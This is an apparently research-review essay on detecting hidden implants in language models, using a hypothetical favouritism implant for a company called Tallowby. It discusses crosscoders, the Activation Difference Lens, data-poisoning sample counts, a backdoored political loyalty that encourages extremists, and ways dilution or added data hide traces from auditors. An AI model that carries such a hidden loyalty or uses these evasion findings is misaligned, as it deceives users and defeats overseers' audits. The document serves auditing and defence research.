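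Much of that advantage disappears when the pretrained base is the reference. At the lengths used earlier (10 for post-training and 1 for the implant), the implant accounts for only 1/101 of the squared difference. The delta loss also does not distinguish a refusal latent from a Tallowby latent.

The zero in the formula reflects another change. Kassem and colleagues designate 20% of the dictionary as shared and reserve the other 80% for differences. More shared latents than difference latents can be active at once, but the shared ones can't reduce the delta loss, so common patterns can't displace the difference latents in reducing it.

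They also add text that the models write. They sample 200,000 general prompts and have the reference model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then run every prompt and reply through both models. A fine-tuned model's replies are more likely than web text to contain whatever it learned. These contrastive texts supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If one prompt in 5,000 concerned business software, each model would answer 20 of them, and Tallowby would come first in about 12 of the suspect model's replies and 5 of the reference model's. That is more than ten mentions in 100 million tokens of general text, but still very little to learn from.

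### Ten implants, none of them favouritism

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models with a known, deliberately trained peculiarity.

| What the fine-tune taught | Organisms | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact about baking cakes, or about a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | Llama |
| Hinting at the secret word "gold" without saying it | 1 | Gemma |
| A preference for cats, learned from sequences of numbers | 1 | Qwen |
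| Bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, which led to wider misbehaviour | 6 | Llama and Qwen |

For each organism, they selected the three difference latents with the highest relative decoder norm. They added or subtracted each latent's decoder vector while the model generated text, and read the texts that activated the latent most. The method succeeded if a latent changed the trained behaviour and its top texts matched that behaviour. It succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, an idea from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents, succeeded on four each, although the paper lists five for the one with 200.

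All three baselines found the bad-advice implants in Qwen but missed the same kinds of implant in Llama. Whether a latent appears therefore depends on more than the implant itself. The reported ablations remove the fine-tuning data or enlarge the dictionary but never remove the three changes one at a time, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

The cat preference is the closest to favouritism, and it gave the weakest result. On unrelated prompts, steering with its latent had weak and inconsistent effects. In the reference model, steering produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The effect was clearer when the prompt asked for a favourite animal, where subtracting the latent made the fine-tuned model answer that it had none. An auditor looking for Tallowby might likewise see little until they asked about accounting software. In a separate test, a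 language model tried to infer each fine-tune's purpose from five top texts and two steered replies. Its scores for false facts and bad advice were comparable to those of the Activation Difference Lens (a simpler method that reads averaged activation differences), but its scores for cats were lower.

By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which may be partly why the texts that most activated the cat latent contained number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues retrained the crosscoder without that data for two of the settings, bad advice and the Kansas vote, and found the same kinds of latent. They didn't report this check for cats.

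No organism favoured a person, company or state; the Kansas fine-tune taught a false election result. Each organism differed from the model it was compared with only by a narrow fine-tune, so no comparison included broad post-training. To check for false alarms, the team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every difference latent had a relative norm close to 0.5, so the method didn't invent a difference between them. For Tallowby, a more useful control would be two models separated by ordinary, innocent post-training, where many latents would stand out for legitimate reasons. Even the narrow bad-advice fine-tunes produced a prominent latent for refusals alongside the one for harmful advice.

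### Reserved latents find political slants

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the opposite extreme in their cross-architecture work. They compared the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models differ in design, pretraining data and post-training, so a small preference could be hard to find among the many other differences.

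Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves 5% of the dictionary for each model, about 6,550 latents apiece, and shares the other 90%. As in the tool-use study by Shportko and colleagues, a reserved latent isn't used to reconstruct the other model's activations. Llama's reconstruction error therefore can't push a latent reserved for Qwen to become a shared one. On simulated data with 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the alternatives did, especially when the dictionary was too small, but it usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. In every design, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

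Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen's reserved part that they call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but when they subtracted the latent, it described the protests, the military's use of force and the civilian casualties. When they added the latent, Qwen defended the government's policies as a way to maintain stability. They also found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama's part, and adding it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority.

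They measured these effects on 30 prompts per latent at a range of strengths, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored each answer for slant and coherence. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also used a separately trained linear map to carry each direction into the other model, where it did not produce similar behaviour. Both latents got the highest possible score for exclusivity, but that score is weak evidence that a latent is important. A random sample of other latents with the same score includes latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for dowries and a web programming framework in Qwen.

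The steering evidence for a slant in normal use is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Subtracting the CCP latent changed Qwen's answers, so the latent seems to contribute to a slant that Qwen shows in normal use. Subtracting the American latent had no interpretable effect, and Llama's ordinary answer to a question about the United States lists the country's problems along with its strengths. Steering with the latent can make Llama's answers boastful about America, but the experiment doesn't show that Llama favours America without steering.

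Steering was also needed to determine the direction of the slant. The automatic label for the CCP latent describes only a subject, "Chinese human rights issues, political dissent, and persecution of activists and religious groups". Someone who read only the label could have guessed that Qwen criticises the Chinese government.

### Narrower latents come and go

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder five times. Three runs used a reserved share of 5% with different random starting points, and the other two used other shares. They also trained a standard crosscoder for comparison. These runs are the most direct evidence available on whether a narrower political topic gets its own latent.

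| Latent | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Missed | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending, "debt traps" | Missed | Missed | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |
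| Origins of COVID-19 | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |

The broad latent appears every time, while the narrower ones depend on the size of the reserved part and on chance. Even the CCP latent appears every time only if a match is defined generously. In one of the 5% runs, the matching latent's label covers authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones. The standard crosscoder's matching latent has a similarly broad label and ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read the top thousand would have missed it.

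Taiwan and COVID-19 are among the most discussed topics on the web, yet each had no latent in at least one of the three largest runs. An accounting firm with ten mentions in the same text would be much less likely to get one. An auditor could train several crosscoders and pool the results. If a latent appeared independently in a third of runs, the probability of it appearing in at least one of five runs would be $1 - (2/3)^5$, or about 87%. But repetition won't help if the chance of it appearing in each run is close to zero.

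### Did anyone go looking?

Finding a political preference in a huge difference still involved a search, even though the crosscoder's training was unsupervised and nobody told it about China or America. Of the 13,106 reserved latents, 9,262 were active and had understandable descriptions, and Claude flagged 602 of those as potentially harmful. Its instructions were to flag bias and censorship, among other things. Jiralerspong and Bricken then examined the flagged latents, and they acknowledge that earlier research on topics that language models refuse to discuss had led them to expect the ideological ones.

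Anthropic's post about the work, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), presents CCP alignment as an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. That seems too strong, because the researchers already suspected this slant and a single question about Tiananmen would have revealed it. A better example is a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers found it in a second comparison, with a DeepSeek model, and had not known about that difference in behaviour beforehand.

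Still, the researchers found the political latents among thousands of irrelevant differences, because they used automatic descriptions to cut the list to a few hundred. Most of the remaining latents concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and other ordinary safety topics, and many of those had near-duplicates in the other model's reserved part. This filtering could easily remove a Tallowby latent. Its top texts would be about invoices and payroll, and a language model asked whether "advice on accounting software" is harmful would probably answer no. An auditor worried about favouritism would need a filter that also picks out named organisations and people, and would then have to steer with each candidate latent to see whether it carries a preference.

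The slants are also easier to find than an implant. They span many subjects that come up often in web text and chats, and they developed over the full training of two separate models, whereas the Tallowby preference came from a few thousand conversations. Anthropic points out that the crosscoder cannot show whether a developer intended the slants, and Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their method as a first step whose findings need checking by other means.

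It may also work less well for comparing a base model with its fine-tune, the comparison an auditor most wants to make. In preliminary tests on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are nearly identical latents that appear in both models' exclusive parts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw a similar symmetry between base and fine-tuned models, and reproduced it in simulated data by letting two models use the same concepts in partly different contexts. If a favouritism implant mainly changes where the model uses its existing concept of Tallowby, the auditor might find a Tallowby latent on each side and mistake the pair for an artefact.

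## Why do narrow fine-tunes leave a trace, and is it visible against all of post-training?

A crosscoder can miss a preference by failing to learn a latent for it. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) avoids this problem because it has no dictionary of latents. It averages the difference between two models' activations over thousands of unrelated texts and translates the average into words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the method and tested it on 33 models with known implants. An AI agent that saw the results could name at least the general subject of the implant in 30 of them.

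In every case, though, the model learned the implant last, from training data that contained little else. Someone hiding a preference in an assistant's post-training data would probably mix it with much other data and continue training afterward. Whether ADL would detect the preference then depends on why the trace appears.

### Averaging over unrelated text

The team took 10,000 texts from a pretraining corpus, without regard to what each suspect model had learned, and ran them through the reference model and the suspect. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. At position $j$ of text $x$, the difference is

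$$\delta_j(x) = h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x)$$

and ADL uses its average over all the texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_x \delta_j(x)$$

The result is five vectors, one for each position. Averaging shrinks changes that appear only on certain texts and leaves changes that appear on every text at full length.

The first position holds a special start marker that Gemma models receive before the text. A language model computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones, so the text cannot affect the activation at this marker. The activation is therefore the same for all 10,000 texts, and so is the difference. If that difference is related to baking, the suspect model represents baking before it has processed any of the text.

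The most informative of the five positions varies with the model and the implant. The team also checked the first 128 positions and found that later ones generally contain less information about the fine-tuning, though still some.

### From a vector to words

The simplest way to translate a vector is the logit lens. It treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into token probabilities in the usual way:

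$$p = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(\bar{\delta}_j)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into logits, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. But $\bar{\delta}_j$ comes from the middle of the model, and half the layers have yet to process it. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the logit lens assumes that a direction at an intermediate layer already has the meaning it would have at the output. Their variant, ADL-J, first multiplies the difference by a matrix $J_\ell$, which estimates how a change at layer $\ell$ of the reference model would alter the final activation. ADL-J therefore decodes the effect of the difference instead of its raw direction.

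Patchscope handles the same problem by letting the model do the remaining computation. The prompt contains the pairs "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes next. At the middle layer, the researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference, $\lambda \bar{\delta}_j$, and records which tokens the model predicts. If the vector represents baking, the model should predict a token like "cake".

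Words from the prompt often appear in the output, so the team ran three versions of the prompt with different words and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 in all three. To choose $\lambda$, they rescaled the difference to the typical length of the suspect's activations and tried 30 multipliers from 0.5 to 200. GPT-5 mini then picked the multiplier that gave the largest set of tokens with related meanings. Because of the rescaling, the original length of $\bar{\delta}_j$ doesn't affect the readout, so a weak shift is as readable as a strong one if it makes up most of the average.

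To steer the suspect model, the team added $\alpha \bar{\delta}_j$ to its activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests. To set $\alpha$, they searched on each of three prompts for the largest value at which a grading model still rated at least eight of ten replies as coherent, then averaged the three values. A model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

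The middle layer is a compromise between token readouts and steering. In tests on two small models and three false facts, the readouts became more relevant with depth and were best at the last layer, while steering worked best in the middle. The strong readouts at the last layer suggest that comparing logits should work well too. Diff Mining compares logits this way, and Kocher and colleagues report that it finds fine-tuning objectives even among normal-looking data.

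### Thirty-three implants

| Implant | Models that received it | Number of implanted models |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, taught through synthetic documents | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 20 |
| Harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
| Hints at a secret word ("smile", "leaf" or "gold") | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |
| A preference for cats | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |

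The paper's main text sometimes calls one of these models Llama 3.2 8B, but its figures and appendices give the size as 1B. The latter must be correct, because Meta released no 8B model in the 3.2 series.

For the false facts, the team used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose the same claim. Each model was trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens. The five subjects were cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion, a comment that supposedly makes programmers skip code they should review, Roman concrete, and a drug called Relyvrio. The drug documents state that an advisory committee voted 12–0 to recommend it and that it slowed patients' decline by 37%. Their subject matter is close to commercial favouritism because they present one product favourably, but they train the model to believe claims about the product rather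 than to recommend it.

At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens for the activation difference were relevant to the implant. The average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. Relevance was judged by a grading model that had been told what the implant was. When the team repeated this step with two other graders, the three agreed only moderately on individual tokens, but with every grader the difference gave many more relevant tokens than the baselines.

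### How much the agent worked out

A grader who knows the answer can recognise "Culinary" as a clue more easily than an auditor who doesn't. So the team also asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. The agent received the top 20 tokens from both readouts at all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered reply to each of the 20 requests. The team told it that the behaviour might be subtle but gave no hint of the subject. It could then send a few prompts to both models. A chat-only agent got the unsteered replies and could send up to 50 prompts.

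Another model compared each agent's description with the truth and scored it from 1 to 5. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% in the last row may be a percentage of individual runs. Either way, the chat-only agent almost never worked out the details.

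The middle column is less impressive than it looks for an auditor concerned with favouritism. For false facts, a score of 2 requires only the rough topic. The grader's instructions give the example of documents about Mercedes's rising productivity, where "business strategy" is enough for a 2, so an agent could pass without naming the company. By the same standard, "accounting software" would pass for Tallowby. For harmful advice, an agent could score 2 by recognising that the data concerned medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad.

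To score a 4 on a false fact, the agent must state about a quarter of the key claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. It did so for fewer than a third of the models. For Gemma 3 1B trained on false baking tips, it concluded that the model had been tuned for technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms. This scored a 3 because it identified the subject but included few of the actual tips, such as baking cakes at 450°F.

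The harmful-advice models come closer to testing whether an auditor can detect the direction of a slant, since the auditor has to notice how the model treats a subject as well as which subject it is. The agent reliably noticed that something was wrong in three of the six models when it had only the readouts and steered replies. An agent examining Tallowby might similarly report "business software" and mistake the fine-tune for an honest product assistant.

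The chat-only agent did well on the secret-word models because their replies make it obvious that they are playing a guessing game. A favouritism implant is unlikely to be so obvious in chat. The chat-only agent also depends more on the ability of its underlying model. With a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, the chat-only score fell from 39% to 12%, while the agent with ADL results scored 97%, slightly more than before. This comparison comes from a single run, but it suggests that ADL makes the task easy enough for a weaker agent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a newer agent might learn more from chat alone.

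All 33 models had an implant, and the agent's task was to describe it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden objective in a model without an implant.

### The model that prefers cats

The model that prefers cats is again the closest to favouritism. Its training data consists only of number sequences and never mentions the preference it induces, so researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

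Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", but a formatting token ranked first with 95% of the probability, so an auditor has to read down the list. Steering gave more direct evidence. A request for a joke about a barista produced a reply about cosy coffee for cat lovers. Before sending any prompts, the agent correctly concluded that the model had learned to love cats. *Delta-Crosscoder* had more difficulty with a preference of this kind.

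The training data never mentioned cats, so the trace can't simply reflect words that were common in it. The activations contained information about the preference itself. One encouraging implication is that a preference for Tallowby might leave a trace even if the training conversations rarely used the company's name.

There are also reasons not to expect the same success. The result comes from one model, which the team chose because it was the only openly available one that reliably showed its intended preference. "Tallowby" would break into several tokens, whereas "cat" is a common word with its own token. A general fondness for cats may also affect text on many subjects, while the Tallowby preference matters only when someone asks about a product the company sells.

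### Why an implant leaks into unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting, which means learning something that helps on the training data but not elsewhere. In narrow fine-tuning, every example shares a subject, so a model that constantly represents that subject will predict the examples better. The training data has no documents on other subjects, where doing this would make the model's predictions worse.

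A deliberately crude calculation shows the size of the incentive. Suppose "cake" makes up 1% of the tokens in the baking documents and 0.01% of the tokens in ordinary text. Imagine a model that ignores context and assigns "cake" a fixed probability $q$ at every position. If the true frequency is $p$, this word contributes an average loss per token of

$$-p \ln q - (1 - p) \ln(1 - q)$$

Raising $q$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the loss on the baking documents from 0.092 to 0.056 but raises the loss on ordinary text from 0.001 to 0.011. Training only on baking documents favors this change because the training loss doesn't include the increase on ordinary text.

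A real model uses context. After half a page on sponge cakes, it predicts "cake" even without a constant bias, so the bias helps little. At the start of a document the model has almost no context, so the bias should help most there. This may partly explain why the first few positions are so informative.

The overfitting account makes a prediction that the team could test. Removing the bias should make the suspect worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To remove it, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part of the reference model's activation:

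$$\tilde{h}_j = P h_j^{\text{reference}} + (I - P)\, h_j^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. For example, if activations had two numbers and $\bar{\delta}$ pointed along the first, a suspect activation of $(3, 4)$ and a reference activation of $(1, 5)$ would give $(1, 4)$. The suspect model then continues its computation from the altered activation, and the change in its loss shows what that direction contributed.

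Replacing any part of an activation could do some damage, so the team needed a baseline. They replaced 64 other directions, one at a time, each the difference between the reference model's activations at two random positions in chat data. These are a fairer comparison than random vectors, which might point in directions the model hardly uses.

They ran the test on three small models, averaging over three false facts:

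| Model | Loss on the fine-tuning documents | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rose | Fell |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rose | Fell |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rose | Rose slightly, about as much as the baseline |

The rise on the fine-tuning documents shows that the direction helps the model predict them, but so would a direction that encoded something generally worth learning. The fall on ordinary text is better evidence of overfitting, because it shows that the model predicts most text better without the bias. Gemma 3 1B doesn't show this fall. The team attributes this to fine-tuning having moved the model's activations so far from the reference model's that replacing any direction was disruptive, which fits its unusually high baseline. That is plausible, but it means the Gemma result isn't evidence either way on whether the bias harms predictions on ordinary text. The test also covered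 only false facts, so it doesn't establish that the cat preference leaves a trace for the same reason.

The training technique doesn't seem to cause the trace. Most of the 33 models received their implants through LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When the team retrained three models with all the weights free to change, the trace became slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, it was so strong that relevant tokens appeared in a readout of the suspect model's average activation, even without subtracting the reference model's.

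Someone who knew about ADL might try to prevent the trace during training. The team tested subtracting the component of every middle-layer activation along the five difference vectors throughout fine-tuning. This weakened the trace only modestly and made the implant harder for the agent to identify in just one of three models. Adding unrelated text to the training data was much more effective, as the overfitting account predicts. A model that represents baking everywhere then loses accuracy on the unrelated text, so it can learn to represent baking only when the context calls for it.

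### Against the pretrained base

These comparisons used the chat model that had received the implant as the reference. The team then repeated the analysis for the five false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the pretrained base as the reference instead.

The trace was weaker, with fewer relevant tokens and steered text that resembled the fine-tuning documents less. But both measures still clearly revealed the implants despite the other changes from post-training. The agent's scores did not differ significantly from those in the easier comparison, though with only ten models and a noisy score, a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

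This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a post-training shift of length 10 swamped an implant of length 1. One possible explanation is that ordinary post-training changes a great deal but adds little that is both constant and readable. Chat data covers many subjects, so no single subject helps on all of it.

The paper's appendix supports this explanation. The team applied ADL to the difference between the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, with no implant in either. The readouts contained about as many relevant tokens as the baselines, and steering did not make replies noticeably more like chat data. Qwen3 1.7B was a partial exception because the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant at one position, but they were phrases such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of", whose connection to chat tuning is unclear. The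 team didn't have the real post-training data and used a public chat dataset instead, which makes a faint trace easier to miss.

They also examined three models trained on subjects broader than a single false fact. These were versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which processes images as well as text, that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. The training examples in these datasets are more varied than those in the narrow datasets, and the trace was almost absent, apart from a small effect in the steered text. An agent that saw only the ADL results still did clearly better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts, but this advantage disappeared when the ADL agent was also allowed five prompts. It often had the right idea at first, then lost it while describing imaginary pictures to the model, because it could send only text.

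Ordinary post-training hardly shows up in ADL's readouts, so ADL is well suited to picking out a narrow fine-tune against that background but badly suited to finding a change that resembles ordinary post-training. A favouritism implant could be either kind of change, depending on how someone trains it.

If an attacker downloads a finished assistant, trains it only on Tallowby conversations and uploads the result, the situation is much like the experiment. The pretrained base would probably be a good enough reference, and ADL would have a reasonable chance of revealing that business software was a subject of the training. The attacker would have fewer examples, though, with a few thousand conversations instead of the experiment's 40,000 documents, and in Qwen3 1.7B a smaller training set left both a weaker trace and a weaker belief.

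An employee could instead add the same conversations to the assistant's main post-training data. Other examples would then surround the Tallowby conversations, so a constant bias towards business software would raise the loss on most of the data. Later stages of training might also weaken any bias that did form. The comparison with the pretrained base tests neither effect, because all the post-training it adds to the difference came before the implant and so could not have diluted or eroded the bias. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues conclude that the traces in their models are artificially strong compared with those that realistic post-training would leave.

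### A shift on one text in 10,000

An implant that doesn't leak into unrelated text is nearly invisible to ADL, however strong it is where it applies. Suppose the Tallowby preference shifts the activation by 10 on texts about accounting software and by nothing on any other text. If one of the 10,000 texts concerns accounting software, the average shift is

$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 9{,}999 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 0.001$$

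A preference that leaks into every text, with a shift of 0.1 on each, has an average shift of 0.1. That average is a hundred times larger than that of a preference confined to the relevant text, even though the leaking preference is a hundred times weaker on that text.

Patchscope rescales the average before decoding it, so the implant's small size of 0.001 matters only because the other differences between the models don't cancel completely. If the difference on a typical text is about 5 away from the mean difference, an average over 10,000 texts still has a random error of about $5 / \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$, which is 50 times the size of the implant. A million texts would reduce the error to 0.005 but leave the implant at 0.001, since one text in 10,000 would still concern accounting software. The auditor would need 25 million texts to shrink the error to the size of the implant, and any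 constant shift from ordinary post-training would remain.

Even the one relevant text might contribute nothing, because ADL reads only the first five tokens, and an article about accounting software may not have mentioned its subject by then. The contribution at a start marker is necessarily zero, since no text has yet appeared to trigger the preference.

An auditor could choose better tokens to examine. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies models that describe activations in ordinary sentences, and applies them to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. This approach did not perform as well as ADL on the harmful-advice implants, possibly because the descriptions emphasised format over subject. It also found differences at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the tag that introduces the assistant.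 In a chat, that tag comes after the user's question, so a preference that depends on the question could already be active there.

The auditor could then replace the web pages with 50 questions about each of 200 kinds of product. Averaging all 10,000 questions together would still reduce a shift of 10 to 0.05, about the size of the random error. Averaging each kind of product separately would keep the full shift of 10 in the accounting group, with an error of about $5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.7$. The auditor would have 200 readouts to examine instead of one, and most would show only the ordinary effects of post-training on how an assistant talks about products.

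## Does a favouritism implant still work as a small share of the training data?

Mixing the Tallowby conversations into a million ordinary examples would let an employee make the preference harder to detect, because unrelated data weakens the constant shift that ADL measures. But the same dilution might also weaken the preference. If the shift and the preference always weakened together, diluted implants would hardly matter, because any implant too weak to detect would also be too weak to make the model favour anyone.

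The most direct evidence about the behaviour comes from Lamerton and Roger, who reported in May 2026 on models they had trained to favour one politician. In their test conversations, the models still favoured the politician when only about 3% of the training data contained the favouritism, but this mostly disappeared when an auditing agent tried to elicit it in its own conversations.

### A loyalty to one politician

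Lamerton and Roger started from Qwen2.5 assistants with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user with extreme political views wants to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, the trained model encourages the user, where an ordinary assistant should refuse. In other conversations it behaves normally. This behaviour is more harmful than the Tallowby tilt and occurs under a far rarer condition. But it resembles favouritism more than a fixed-trigger backdoor does, because the model has to recognise the situation from its meaning and respond in its own words.

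The test used 200 new conversations that met the condition, 200 about the same politician that didn't, and 100 in which an equally extreme user supported another politician. A language model that wrote none of the training data generated these conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any reply showed the loyalty. At every size, the trained model showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those about the same politician that didn't, and at most one of the 100 about other politicians.

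A less selective 7B version showed the behaviour in 19 of those 100, although the true number may be nearer 13 because of errors by the judge. It did so most often for politicians who resembled the trained one. A carelessly trained Tallowby preference might also extend to other small accounting firms. An auditor would then have more biased answers to notice, but would find it harder to tell which company the attacker meant to favour.

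### Diluting the loyalty

Lamerton and Roger then trained three more 7B models at lower poison fractions (the share of all training examples that carry the implant). The rest of the data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The first row of the table is the original 7B model.

| Poison fraction | Loyalty shown when the condition was met | When it wasn't met | For another politician | KL divergence on ordinary chats (nats) |
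|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 65% | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.0043 |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.0206 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.0238 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.0239 |

The three diluted models don't differ reliably from one another. With 200 conversations each, the 95% confidence interval is 48.6% to 62.2% for the lowest rate and 57.7% to 70.8% for the highest. The three models average 60.5%, nine points below the original model's rate. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it is small given that the poison fraction fell by a factor of about twenty.

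The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because Lamerton and Roger checked 14 of the conversations in which the condition was met and the judge had reported the loyalty, and agreed with the judge on 12. At that accuracy, a reported rate of 60% would become about 52%. The zeros for other politicians matter more than the exact rate, because a model that had merely become willing to help extremists would have helped those politicians' supporters too.

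### Share and count

Lamerton and Roger changed the poison fraction by adding ordinary data, and kept the amount of implant data almost constant. Each diluted model had about 48,000 exposures to the implant, counting an example again whenever training repeated it. At 12.5%, the whole run therefore had about 384,000 exposures. At 3.125% it had

$$\frac{48{,}000}{0.03125} \approx 1.5 \text{ million}$$

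The original model had a similar number of implant exposures, roughly 53,000 going by the paper's figures. The experiment therefore tests whether a large amount of ordinary data cancels the effect of a fixed amount of implant data, and for this loyalty it mostly didn't. It does not test whether less implant data would have worked.

For Tallowby, the quantity of implant data is the more doubtful part. Suppose the employee adds 3,000 conversations to a run of 1.5 million examples, and the model sees each of them once. The implant then makes up 0.2% of the data, far below any share Lamerton and Roger tried, and the model sees implant examples a sixteenth as many times as theirs did. If only the count matters, the low share is irrelevant, but the sixteenfold drop in exposures may be enough to make the implant fail.

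There is good evidence that, at least for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

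Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the employee's situation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

### A phrase needs fewer examples than a loyalty

Souly and colleagues leave open whether behaviours more complex than producing gibberish after a trigger need more data. A comparison by Lamerton and Roger suggests that they do. They used the same training method to teach the 7B model a fixed phrase declaring its love for the politician. This backdoor began to work between 640 and 832 samples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty took about 60,000 samples to reach 70%.

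Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. That is plausible, but the ratio of nearly seventy to one is only a rough guide. The 60,000 samples include conversations in which the model should behave normally. The published learning curve covers only the fixed phrase, so the smallest number of examples needed to produce a useful loyalty is unknown.

The model also learned to produce the fixed phrase, a declaration of love, in response to the trigger much earlier than it learned to withhold it otherwise. At around 1,024 samples, it produced the phrase on 21% of the prompts that lacked the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. If other implants develop the same way, one trained on few examples might work but also appear where it shouldn't, which would help an auditor.

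The Tallowby tilt could need fewer examples than the political loyalty. Recommending accounting software doesn't require the model to overcome its refusal training, and the employee only wants Tallowby to come first 60 times in 100 instead of 25. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work on T5, an older language model, in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. That effect is closer to a slant than gibberish is. But a base model has learned a lot about a famous politician and very little about a small accounting firm, so some of the training might be needed to teach it what Tallowby is. A reasonable guess is somewhere between hundreds and tens of thousands of examples, but no experiment here narrows that range.

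The order of training may also matter. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, even though every version had started with nearly perfect success. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models had no clean stage afterwards, so an implant placed early in post-training might end up weaker than theirs did.

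### What a divergence of 0.02 nats can hide

The last column of the table shows how far each model's predictions on WildChat moved from those of the original Qwen assistant. If $P_i(v)$ is the original assistant's probability for token $v$ at position $i$ of a reply, and $Q_i(v)$ is the trained model's, the average KL divergence over $N$ positions is

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_v P_i(v)\,\ln\frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)}$$

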